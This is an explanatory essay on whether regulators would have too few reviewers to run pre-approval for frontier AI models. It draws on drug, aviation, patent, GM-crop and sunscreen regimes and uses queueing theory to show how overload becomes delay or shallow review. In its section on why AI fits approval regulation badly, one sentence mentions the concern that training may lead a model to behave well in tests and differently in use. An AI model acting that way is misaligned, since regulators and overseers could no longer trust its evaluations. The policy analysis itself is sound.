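# Reviewer shortages in approval regimes, and what they mean for AI

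## Pre-approval for AI and the objection that there are too few reviewers

Pre-approval, or prior approval, means that nobody may release a product or an AI model, or charge a price, until a regulator agrees. The best-known American example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a drug company can market it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similar power over aircraft designs. Since 2023, company heads, politicians and researchers have proposed similar rules for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

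A recurring objection to pre-approval for AI is that regulators would have too few reviewers. A regulator's reviewer capacity is the number of applications it can examine properly in a given time with the people, skills and equipment it has. If applications exceed that capacity, critics expect one of two failures. Developers may wait so long that the delay amounts to a de facto ban, or the regulator may rubber-stamp applications, approving them without an examination that could detect the faults the review is meant to catch.

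### Pre-approval and its alternatives

Pre-approval is one of several ways to control a risky product. They differ mainly in when the state reviews the product and what happens to it during the review. Under pre-approval, the product stays off the market until the state approves it.

Under a notify-and-sell rule, a firm gives the regulator or the public certain information and may then release its product without waiting for a reply. The draft Great American AI Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would work this way for frontier models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a developer would have to publish a transparency report on intended uses, risk assessments and mitigation steps before or at deployment.

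A third possibility is to let firms sell freely and hold them responsible for harm later, in court or before an enforcement agency. Encode, an AI policy group, says any policymaker dealing with a dangerous product faces a choice between checking safety beforehand and punishing harm afterwards. American technology policy has mostly favoured punishment afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Encode quotes, describes the country's regime for computing as "ex-post and responsive in character".

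The state can also license the firm instead of the product. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, explains in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that licensing excludes anyone without a licence and imposes duties on licence holders. England used it in 1552 to control disorder in alehouses, and the FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. A licensed firm can usually release new products without separate approval for each, and the regulator's main threat is to revoke the licence.

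In the AI debate, the word "licence" covers both the licensing of firms and the approval of products, which causes some confusion. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, separates the stages at which a government could require a licence. The owner of a large computing cluster could need one to host training, the developer could need another to train a model there, and the developer could then apply for a third to put the finished model into use. The third licence is a form of product pre-approval. The distinction affects the workload because a regulator that licenses firms decides roughly once per firm, while one that approves products decides once per model and perhaps again for each altered version.

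### What approval regulation is, and why AI fits it badly

In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the FDA's system "approval regulation". Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before the firm takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The definition excludes testing without a regulator's veto and barriers to entry that aren't based on tests.

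The veto and the tests reinforce each other, because the veto lets the regulator dictate how firms test, and the tests give it evidence on which to base a veto. The regulator usually sets a higher bar than firms would set for themselves, so they test more than they otherwise would. A company that plans to submit more products also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments before the decision, and comparatively little from the decision itself.

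All this depends on conditions that the drug industry meets. The regulator can identify the thing it regulates (a molecule) and the firms that make it. It has established ways to measure the risks and can check whether a firm has run the required tests. A company would find it hard to launch a medicine in secret, and the number of firms is large but manageable. Carpenter and Ezell examine these conditions for frontier AI and find problems with most of them.

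One difficulty is deciding when a changed model counts as a new product. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a developer or customer can change a model's abilities by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by embedding it in other software. These changes also make evidence hard to pool. Thousands of patients take the same pill, but a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next.

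The risks of AI are harder to measure than those of drugs. Doctors know what liver damage from a drug looks like and how often to expect it. Nobody has comparable probabilities for catastrophic harms from AI, and some of those harms may be ones nobody has thought of. Red-teamers attack models to find their weaknesses, but they tend to try scenarios they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite the concern that training may lead a model to behave well in tests but differently in use.

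Regulators also have limited information about AI models, because developers share little about their proprietary models and the company that deploys a model is often not the one that built it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners as of May 2022. A check at the point of release may also come too late, because a thief can steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug does no harm sitting on a shelf. Finally, developers in countries with laxer rules can undercut any national regime.

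Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest of these obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not say that approval regulation for AI is impossible. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. The American law of 1906 allowed the government only to inspect and remove drugs already on sale. Review before marketing came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962.

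### Who has proposed it, and why

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in the 2010s, arguing that complex drugs and opaque algorithms pose similar problems for a regulator. Pre-approval for AI reached a wide audience in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Altman also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, asked for an FDA-like regime for large-scale deployment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a position similar to Altman's. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework, and Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) for requiring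 a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. Supporters were all concerned about the size of the possible harm and, as Smith explains, feared that liability would apply only after the damage had happened.

Political interest in licensing then faded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, but that the federal government later worried about overregulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

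*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute during this lull, made the fullest case for checking AI before it reaches the market. The institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examines what the FDA's methods achieve and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It argues that a regulator has the most power just before a product enters the market, because a company that cannot sell without permission has a strong reason to comply. The FDA's power to act drops noticeably once the product is on sale. AI companies don't need permission to sell, and AI Now observes that rich ones can budget for fines.

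AI Now also thinks that demanding evidence from AI developers would produce knowledge about systems that remain opaque. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The demand would also force attention to whether a product does what its maker claims, which AI policy tends to neglect. The FDA weighs efficacy together with safety, and AI Now argues that nobody can judge whether an AI system's benefits outweigh its harms without evidence of the benefits.

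On this view, friction itself has some value. AI Now recalls a general sense in 2023, when its project began, that a frenzied industry needed some. The institute says the FDA's methods translate best to particular applications, where a reviewer can test a defined use. For the base models underneath, listing every possible harm in advance may prove intractable, and financial regulation, which considers risks that spread through a whole system, may be the better guide. AI Now also says that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition and that user fees, which applicants pay to fund reviews, can make the agency beholden to the industry.

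Some later proposals would require approval earlier, before a model is trained. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal basis for a system in which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or offer access to it over the internet. Mark and Scher reason that governments usually act after a catastrophe, which may be too late with a misaligned AI system, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, into a regulator with power to license. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Large data centres and developers who build applications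 on a licensed model would also need licences.

Pre-approval came up again in Washington in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had shown how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release such models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June made review voluntary. Because the government later restricted particular releases, Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

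Two leading developers that month published schemes that differ on the veto. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, takes the FAA as its model. It proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei argues that transparency was enough while the risks were vague, but that they no longer are.

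OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would also require evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, known as CAISSI since autumn 2026), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, would carry out the evaluation. But CAISI would only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to deploy. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, Amodei has proposed approval regulation but OpenAI has not. Three years earlier, however, Altman had asked for an agency that could withhold a licence.

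### The objection in five premises

The objection from a shortage of reviewers is an argument with several steps, and its users seldom state them all. Set out in full, it runs:

1. More applications would arrive than the regulator could examine properly.
2. The excess would have to turn into delay or into shallow review.
3. For an AI model, a delay of months amounts to a ban.
4. The government could not raise its reviewer capacity in time.
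5. Some other arrangement would do better.

The objection's conclusion is that governments should not require pre-approval for frontier models. The claim about months of delay matters only if overloaded reviewers create a queue. If they do shallow reviews instead, models come out on time, and the complaint is that the public gets an assurance the reviews don't support. The claim about capacity rules out hiring more reviewers as a remedy. The argument also needs the comparison with other arrangements, because pre-approval with too few reviewers might still be better than no pre-approval.

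Whether requests for approval would exceed reviewers' capacity depends a good deal on what needs approval. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposal, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, the government could test models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Carpenter and Ezell likewise think that the rising cost of training could leave something like an oligopoly, with few enough firms for a regulator to manage. They also give reasons the number might grow, including cheaper training methods and the many companies that modify or deploy other people's models. Requiring approval for AI applications, where the AI Now Institute thinks it fits best, would presumably bring in far more products than requiring it for base models. OpenAI proposes to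 limit the reviews by covering only the most capable systems and setting thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

Critics who claim that the excess must turn into delay or shallow review can draw on both developers. Amodei expects AI to produce new drug candidates faster than the FDA and its European counterpart can handle. Without reform, he writes, this will "jam or overload" a system in which a candidate already typically spends seven or eight years. He does not extend the warning to the testing of AI models. OpenAI's proposal openly plans for overload by letting a developer deploy without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or "bandwidth". Khan concludes that OpenAI's gate would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so if CAISI were short-staffed, models would be released without a finished evaluation. The James Madison Institute,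 a free-market think tank in Florida, instead fears a bottleneck, and cites China as a place where even precise, light-touch rules created one.

Some argue that overload need not lead to either of these outcomes, because the regulator could send surplus work to outside organisations. Amodei would let the government authorise private bodies to do the testing, and Smith suggests using contractors and partnerships with industry while the regulator builds up its own staff.

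Opponents of pre-approval argue most forcefully that a delay of months amounts to a ban. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* contrasts development cycles that often last months with the five to nine years that the FAA takes to review a new aircraft. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article written in reply to Hassett, similarly argues that drugs take 10 to 15 years, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. (The figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration, so the FDA's own review is only part of it.) The article adds that delay has uncounted victims, and gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it was available in Europe. The White House evidently worried about delay too, since an earlier draft of the June order gave the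 government up to 90 days to review a model and the final text allowed 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Supporters of pre-approval tend to promise speed, and few defend a wait of many months. Smith calls speed perhaps the most important quality a licensing body could have. Mark and Scher say that an approval scheme for AI would need an agility that earlier regimes lacked, but they concede that American administrative procedure may be too slow to keep up with AI.

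That concession bears on whether the government could raise its capacity in time, which some people who favour regulation also doubt. Smith observed in 2024 that expertise in machine learning was concentrated in industry and universities and lacking in the federal government. Khan thinks OpenAI describes in single sentences what would take several years to build, since certified assessors and methods for measuring some of the gravest risks do not exist yet. More staff alone would not provide what is missing. OpenAI wants lawmakers to develop CAISI's expertise and operations before they make evaluation compulsory.

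Others treat review capacity as something the government can build with money and legislation. OpenAI recommends hiring powers like those used for the government's semiconductor programme, CHIPS for America, along with competitive pay and temporary postings for outside researchers. ArcaMax reported that a draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical technical experts more, but the bill would also end CAISI's authorities three years after enactment. Smith points to the Energy Department's national laboratories as an existing source of technical skill, and Khan accepts that the government could acquire the model access, methods and talent to evaluate models on its own.

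The claim that another arrangement would work better has the widest support, but its supporters want quite different things. Castro would give CAISI more money and keep its testing collaborative. *Out of Control* recommends voluntary testing, standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier propose that labs agree to give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The James Madison Institute endorses their proposal. Wheeler wants more regulation than these writers. He says that in his experience licences ended up protecting the firms that held them, and that a licence for the largest developers would miss the freely available models that anyone can modify. He would have a dedicated federal agency enforce standards of conduct on every provider. *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach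 to AI Oversight* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, calls government oversight long overdue but says that a laboratory test of selected frontier models cannot replace checks along the whole chain of development and use.

Amodei and ControlAI, by contrast, argue that some models are so dangerous that the state needs the power to stop them, and AI Now argues that regulators have the best chance of changing a company's behaviour before its product is sold. Carpenter and Ezell question whether approval, liability and self-regulation are alternatives, since many industries have all three. Londoño rejects FDA-style approval but thinks the informal American practice of 2026 may be worse, because regulators in a formal process at least have to give reasons and allow appeals.

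Some people could accept that reviewers will be scarce and waits long and still want pre-approval, because they find the delay acceptable or even welcome. Mark and Scher write that companies should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that they are aligned and safe. Under that rule, a model that nobody has managed to assess has to wait, however much Mark and Scher would like the agency to be quick. ControlAI would go further and forbid some systems outright, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and any for which the developer cannot make a robust safety case. If the aim is to keep such systems from being built, the objection that slow review amounts to a de facto ban has little force. ControlAI would still give automatic approval to an application built on a licensed model if it brought no significant increase in capability.

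## How a shortage of reviewers becomes delay or shallow review

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how a regulator with too few reviewers ends up with long waits, shallow reviews or some of each. It also explains why long waits start well before applications exceed the number its staff can review.

### Waiting time and spare capacity

Consider a regulator with one team of reviewers, which works on one file at a time and takes files in the order they come in. Applications arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The length of a review also varies at random, so that many are short and a few drag on. Suppose the team could complete 20 reviews a year if it always had a file to work on (a round number for illustration, not an estimate for AI). The average time from application to decision, in years, is then

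1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both are yearly rates. With 16 applications a year, the average is 1/(20 − 16), which is a quarter of a year, or 3 months.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue*, a note for a course on manufacturing, derives this formula from the average length of the queue. The number of pending files rises by one with each application and falls by one with each decision. Over a long period, it must rise from three to four as often as it falls from four to three, and likewise for every other pair of neighbouring numbers. With 16 applications and room for 20 reviews, four pending files are therefore 80% as likely as three, five are 80% as likely as four, and so on. The average number of pending files is arrivals divided by (capacity − arrivals), which here is 16/4, or four.

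Under Little's law, a general result about queues, the average number of pending files equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a file stays pending. If 16 files arrive each year and four are pending on average, a file stays pending for three months on average.

| Applications a year | Share of capacity | Average files pending | Average time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 4 | 3 months |
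| 18 | 90% | 9 | 6 months |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 12 months |
| 24 | 120% | grows by 4 a year | grows without limit |

An increase from 16 to 19 applications, less than a fifth, makes the wait four times as long. The review takes 0.6 months on average in both cases, so an applicant who waits 12 months spends 11.4 of them in line. The line forms because reviewers can't work ahead on applications that haven't arrived. A busy month leaves a backlog that the team can clear only in quiet months, which become rarer as applications approach capacity.

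With 24 applications a year, the formula no longer applies. As Bestavros (2003) explains in lecture notes on computing systems, a queue reaches a steady state only if arrivals stay below capacity. The team decides 20 files a year, so the backlog grows by four each year. After five years, a new applicant has 20 files ahead of it, which is a full year's work.

About one application in twenty takes more than three times the average time, so even at 16 applications a year, a few developers would wait more than nine months.

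Real agencies depart from these assumptions in ways that can lengthen or shorten waits. Rival AI developers tend to respond to each other's releases with their own, so their applications would probably come in clusters, which lengthens waits. More uniform reviews would shorten them. If every review took exactly the same time, the average time in line would halve. A new agency also starts with no backlog and might take years to build up the queue that the formula predicts. But under most changes to the assumptions, waits would still rise steeply near full capacity, which makes small additions of staff valuable. With 19 applications a year, raising capacity from 20 reviews to 21 cuts the average time from application to decision from 12 months to 6.

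### Files that come back

Many applications need more than one review because the regulator sends the file back with questions and the applicant's answer rejoins the queue. Mahmoud (2004) works out the equivalent case for a computer network in which some data packets must pass through the same server again. If a share p of reviews end in questions, each application needs 1/(1 − p) reviews on average, and the average time to a final decision becomes 1/(capacity × (1 − p) − arrivals).

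Suppose the regulator receives 15 applications a year. If none come back, the average time is a fifth of a year, or 2.4 months. If one review in five sends the file back, the 15 applications require 18.75 reviews, and the formula gives 1/(16 − 15), so the average rises to 12 months. A sixteenth application each year would make the backlog grow without limit, although the same team could handle 16 a year in an average of 3 months each if every review were final. The calculation assumes that applicants answer at once. Any time they take to answer adds to the total time but not to the reviewers' work.

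Clearer instructions to applicants can therefore reduce delay as much as new staff can. If the regulator halved the share of returned files to one in ten, the average would fall from 12 months to 4.

Returning applications can also make a regulator look faster than it is. The FDA's targets under the user-fee laws measure the time until the agency acts on an application, and a letter listing deficiencies counts as an action. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) found that the agency generally met these targets. The 1992 law's goal was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months. Yet only 14% of the standard drugs that the FDA eventually approved in those years were approved within 12 months. The paper compares the process with academic publishing, where a journal's prompt reply may be a request to revise and resubmit.

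### Doing less on each file

A regulator that can't hire can avoid a queue by spending less effort on each file. Suppose again that 24 applications arrive each year, with no returned files. To decide them in 3 months on average, the team needs a capacity of 28 reviews a year, because 1/(28 − 24) is a quarter of a year. Staff who now complete 20 reviews a year can complete 28 only by spending 20/28 as much effort on each, a cut of about 29% that would shorten the average review from 13 working days to a little over nine.

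A 20% cut in effort would raise capacity to 25 and hold the average at 12 months. Cutting the last nine percentage points thus saves nine months of waiting. Reviewers who have already started to trim must be tempted to trim a little more.

Whether a cut of this size amounts to rubber-stamping depends on what the reviewers leave out. They may drop only duplicated paperwork, or software may do some of the work faster. But if they drop the one test that would have revealed a dangerous fault, the approval gives little assurance of safety.

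Evidence from the US Patent and Trademark Office suggests that reviewers with less time leave out things that matter. Examiners there spend only 19 hours on an application on average, and the office allows them less time per application after certain promotions. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used more than a million applications to follow individual examiners as they were promoted. They could separate the effect of time from that of seniority because the office generally assigns applications at random within a technical field, and because some promotions raise pay without reducing time.

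As the time examiners had for each application fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and less often objected that an invention was obvious, an objection that takes especially long to prepare. The additional patents seem to have been weaker, since inventors who received American patents from examiners with less time were less likely to obtain protection from the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

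Patent law pushes examiners towards approval, because an examiner who can't give reasons for a refusal has to grant the patent. A drug company, by contrast, has to prove its case, so a hurried drug reviewer might ask for more data instead. But Frakes and Wasserman also point out that granting a patent requires almost no written justification, while a weak refusal invites a reply that someone must read. This would apply to many approval regimes, because a reviewer is finished with an application once it is approved but may see it again if it is refused.

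Shallow review can cost more than it saves. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports an estimate that doubling patent examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in prosecution and litigation.

### Blame for bad approvals and blame for waiting

Overworked reviewers may let files wait or hurry them through, depending partly on which mistake gets them into trouble. Several scholars of the FDA have argued that its staff worry more about approving a bad drug than about holding up a good one. Berndt and colleagues explain that Congress can punish a bad approval, while the suffering that delay causes is much less visible.

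*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay hostile to the agency, makes the same point with the example of a sick child. If a new drug harms the child, reporters can interview the parents and blame the officials who approved it, but if the child dies for lack of a drug still under review, the parents may never learn that the drug existed. The essay also quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing a new form of insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor accepted the evidence but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

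Miller is a critic recalling a single case, but more sympathetic scholars describe a similar incentive. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) describes approval as "reputationally irreversible" because a recall does not repair the agency's reputation and may damage it further by admitting the mistake. The agency therefore always gains something by waiting for more information. *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007) presents a mathematical model of this, in which the regulator approves a product once its estimated benefit, minus its expected harm, passes a threshold that includes the value of waiting. That value falls as accumulating evidence reduces uncertainty.

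This argument reasonably defends some delay, but it is a poor defence of a queue because Carpenter and Grimmer assume that evidence keeps coming in while the regulator waits. An unopened file produces no new evidence, although some may arrive from other countries or from limited use. The problem may be worse for AI. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers need large-scale public use to learn how to improve a model's safeguards. Ball also says that a government that hasn't settled what counts as safe will refuse every request for release. More reviewers would not fix that cause of delay.

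Regulators get blamed for delay when the people waiting can organise. Carpenter and colleagues studied 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000 and found that the agency approved the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. They attribute this to pressure from patients, which eases once a treatment exists. Campaigning for AIDS drugs declined after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and the agency took longer to review later AIDS drugs, at least until 1992.

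In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says that the main penalty for missing a review deadline is criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups. Such pressure can lower the quality of decisions. In Carpenter and Grimmer's calculations, adding a reward for approval before a deadline leads to earlier decisions and more errors. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found surges of approvals even before informal deadlines such as the end of the year. About a fifth of drug approvals come in December surges, and those drugs have more safety problems afterwards. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers hurry to finish pending applications and look less carefully. Under deemed approval, a product counts as approved if the regulator hasn't responded by the deadline, even if no one has made a decision.

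An AI regulator would hear complaints about delay from a few wealthy developers, their investors and their business customers. These groups could organise more easily than patients with an undiagnosed need, so fear of blame might push AI reviewers towards speed more often than it has pushed FDA reviewers.

### Triage

Regulators can ease the tradeoff between delay and shallow review through triage, sorting applications so that some get a faster or lighter review. The FDA gives some drugs priority, based partly on their novelty and whether patients lack a treatment. When Berndt and colleagues wrote, the FDA aimed to review 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within ten.

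A priority track adds no capacity by itself. Suppose that 18 applications arrive each year and take 6 months on average in a single line. If six of them get priority, so that the team takes them first whenever it finishes a file, those six take about 1.4 months and the other 12 take about 8.3. The average over all 18 is still 6 months. With 24 applications a year, the six priority files would still take about a month and a half, but the other 18 would compete for the remaining 14 places, so the entire backlog would build up among ordinary applicants.

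Lighter review frees capacity. If the team can examine half of the 24 applications in half the usual time, the year's work falls to the equivalent of 18 full reviews, and the average time settles at about 5 months.

Sorting applications by risk is difficult because someone has to decide which files need less attention before anyone has examined them. Applicants have an incentive to describe their products as low-risk. An AI model's dangerous abilities may show up only in testing, so sorting could require much of the work it was meant to save. If the law covers only frontier models, few applications may be safe to skim.

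A regulator might instead go faster with companies it knows. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that familiarity accounts for 30% to 55% of the speed advantage that large firms had at the FDA, and they found no consistent sign that political influence explained it. They reason that the agency has less to learn about a company that has submitted many drugs. But they add that a familiar firm may have an advantage even if its safety record is slightly below average. An AI regulator that did the same would favour the established labs, and might give only a routine review to a new model that was nothing like their earlier ones.

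### What delay costs when products age quickly

The same wait matters more when a product has a short useful life. If a drug has ten years of patent protection left when its maker applies for approval, a 3-month wait uses up 2.5% of that time and a 12-month wait uses up 10%. Drug companies have to consider the expected length of FDA review when they decide what to invest in, according to the Mercatus Center's *Pharmaceutical Development and the Approval Process*.

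An AI model may have only months as its developer's flagship. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during those four months, after spending about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. It attributes GPT-5's short run to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. If a 3-month review had delayed GPT-5 but no other release, the model would have lost three-quarters of its time as OpenAI's flagship, and a 6-month review would have ended after GPT-5.2 was already out.

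However, the money lost would have been less than three-quarters of the profit. The $2 billion covers everything OpenAI sold in the period, and many customers would have kept paying for older models. A model also keeps some value after a better one appears. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since February 2024 the median model has led a composite index of capabilities for only about seven weeks, but companies sell models for much longer than that. Ball claims only that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the first few months, before competition reduces their margins, and that every week of delay shortens that period.

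How quickly a lost lead turns into lost sales is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues expect business contracts to hold customers for longer, and models to stay relevant longer than GPT-5 did. But several business customers told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments so that they could switch models (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026).

Much of a developer's loss from a delay comes from rivals that don't face the same delay. Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 January and a competitor will have a better one ready on 1 May. Without review, the developer leads for four months. If only the developer has to wait three months, it leads for one. If both have to wait three months, they release on 1 April and 1 August, and the lead is four months again. The developer still gets its income three months late, but at a 10% annual cost of capital that reduces its value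 by a little over 2%, much as a short delay does for a drug. Delaying both developers equally doesn't help users, who wait three months longer for both models.

The waits would often be unequal. A competitor can overtake a developer whose file comes back for a second review, and a priority track can also change the order. Some foreign developers may not have to wait at all. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and that many people on social media called it a cheaper alternative. A government could protect a delayed developer's sales at home by requiring approval for every model sold there, including foreign ones, but the developer would still lose customers abroad.

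## When waiting amounts to a ban

Most long waits for approval are not bans. Opponents of pre-approval sometimes use "de facto ban" for any delay that costs a company a lot of money, which makes the claim hard to check. A stricter definition has four tests:

1. Nobody may lawfully sell the product without approval.
2. The regulator does not decide within the product's useful life.
3. No published standard tells applicants what evidence would be enough.
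4. No court or appeal body can give relief while it would still help.

A case that meets all four is a full de facto ban. The rule on sales matters because a company that can keep selling while it waits loses less. An insurer in California, for example, can go on selling at its old rates. A sunscreen ingredient may stay useful well beyond a two-year wait, but an AI model may not.

A published standard matters most when the regulator keeps refusing or asking for more data. It lets applicants do the required work or give up, instead of guessing and reapplying. If nobody reviews the applications, a clear standard doesn't help, and the other three tests are enough to show a ban. Courts often provide weak relief, because a judge who finds that an agency has taken too long will usually order it to decide, not to approve.

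Several other obstacles resemble a de facto ban. In an open moratorium, a legislature or agency announces that it will approve nothing for a time. This also keeps products off the market, but companies know not to spend money on applications, and voters and courts know who made the decision. A strict standard isn't a ban if applicants can meet it, as drug companies do when they prove that a medicine works. If only large firms can afford the required tests, small firms may feel banned, but customers can still buy the product from the large ones. Cheaper tests would help those small firms more than extra reviewers would.

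### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union's halt on approving genetically modified (GM) crops comes closest to meeting all four tests. EU law required approval before anyone could import or market a GM crop, and in the late 1990s approvals stopped without a law to that effect. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in August 2003. The EU, whose legal name in the dispute was the European Communities, denied that a moratorium existed.

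In September 2006, a WTO panel found that a "general de facto moratorium" on EU approvals had been in effect between June 1999 and August 2003 (WTO 2006). According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the moratorium was general because it covered every application pending in August 2003, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the European Commission, or both had prevented approvals through action or inaction.

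Approvals stopped for political reasons. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, write that member states decided to give no more approvals until they had agreed on a more rigorous system and put it in place. A lack of reviewers would not explain why approvals stopped for every product, since an understaffed office still finishes some files. More than 25 products were waiting, some with little movement since 1998, according to USTR, the American trade office that argued the case.

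Applicants could satisfy the existing law and still get no approval, and they could not aim for the stricter rules that governments wanted because those rules did not exist yet. They also could not bring a WTO complaint themselves, since only governments can. The final ruling came too late to help them, two years after the EU had ended the moratorium in 2004 by approving a sweet maize called Bt-11. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, notes that the panel therefore made no recommendation about the general moratorium.

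The evidence on useful life is weaker. Some products had waited about five years by August 2003, and the panel provisionally found undue delay for 24 of them. But "undue" means unjustified, so the panel could reach that finding without deciding whether any seed had become obsolete.

The panel's finding on the moratorium was about delay, not about whether GM crops were safe. The *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* from the Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, stresses that a moratorium might still be justifiable in some circumstances. The panel did examine the science behind open bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg on particular crops that the EU had already approved, and it found the evidence insufficient. When a country bans a crop openly, a court has at least some reasons to examine.

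### New sunscreen ingredients in the United States

The FDA regulates sunscreens as over-the-counter drugs. A rulebook called a monograph lists the permitted active ingredients, and a sunscreen that meets the monograph's conditions needs no separate approval. To get an ingredient added, a company must convince the FDA that the ingredient is "generally recognized as safe and effective". The agency added none between the late 1990s and June 2026, according to the law firm Venable's *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol* (2026).

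Congress tried to speed up sunscreen reviews with the Sunscreen Innovation Act of 2014, which set deadlines for the FDA's answers. The agency met them by replying that it needed more data, which did not allow any new products to be sold. Its deficiency letters for drugs also meet deadlines without approving the drug.

In 2020 the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, replaced full rulemaking for over-the-counter drugs with a faster system of administrative orders. Venable's *FDA Takes Steps to Modernize Sunscreen Options* (2025) explains that the law did not lower the scientific standard. On 23 September 2024 the manufacturer DSM Nutritional Products used the new system to ask the FDA to permit the sunscreen ingredient bemotrizinol. The FDA issued a proposed order on 12 December 2025, took public comments until 26 January and published its final order on 10 June 2026, a little under 21 months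 after the request. Companies may now use bemotrizinol at concentrations up to 6%.

Bemotrizinol was the first active ingredient of any kind to join a monograph through the new system. *FDA Proposes First New Sunscreen Ingredient in Decades* (Werner, Roberson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA has acknowledged its past delays and promised to streamline the process further. But FDA's *Final Administrative Order* mentions a separate, pending proposal that would set new conditions for selling every sunscreen under the monograph, including those with bemotrizinol.

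Two decades without an addition had much the same effect as a ban for anyone hoping to use a new ingredient. However, applicants could at least learn from the FDA's replies what data it lacked. Bemotrizinol also kept its commercial value despite the wait, since DSM still thought it worth a request in 2024.

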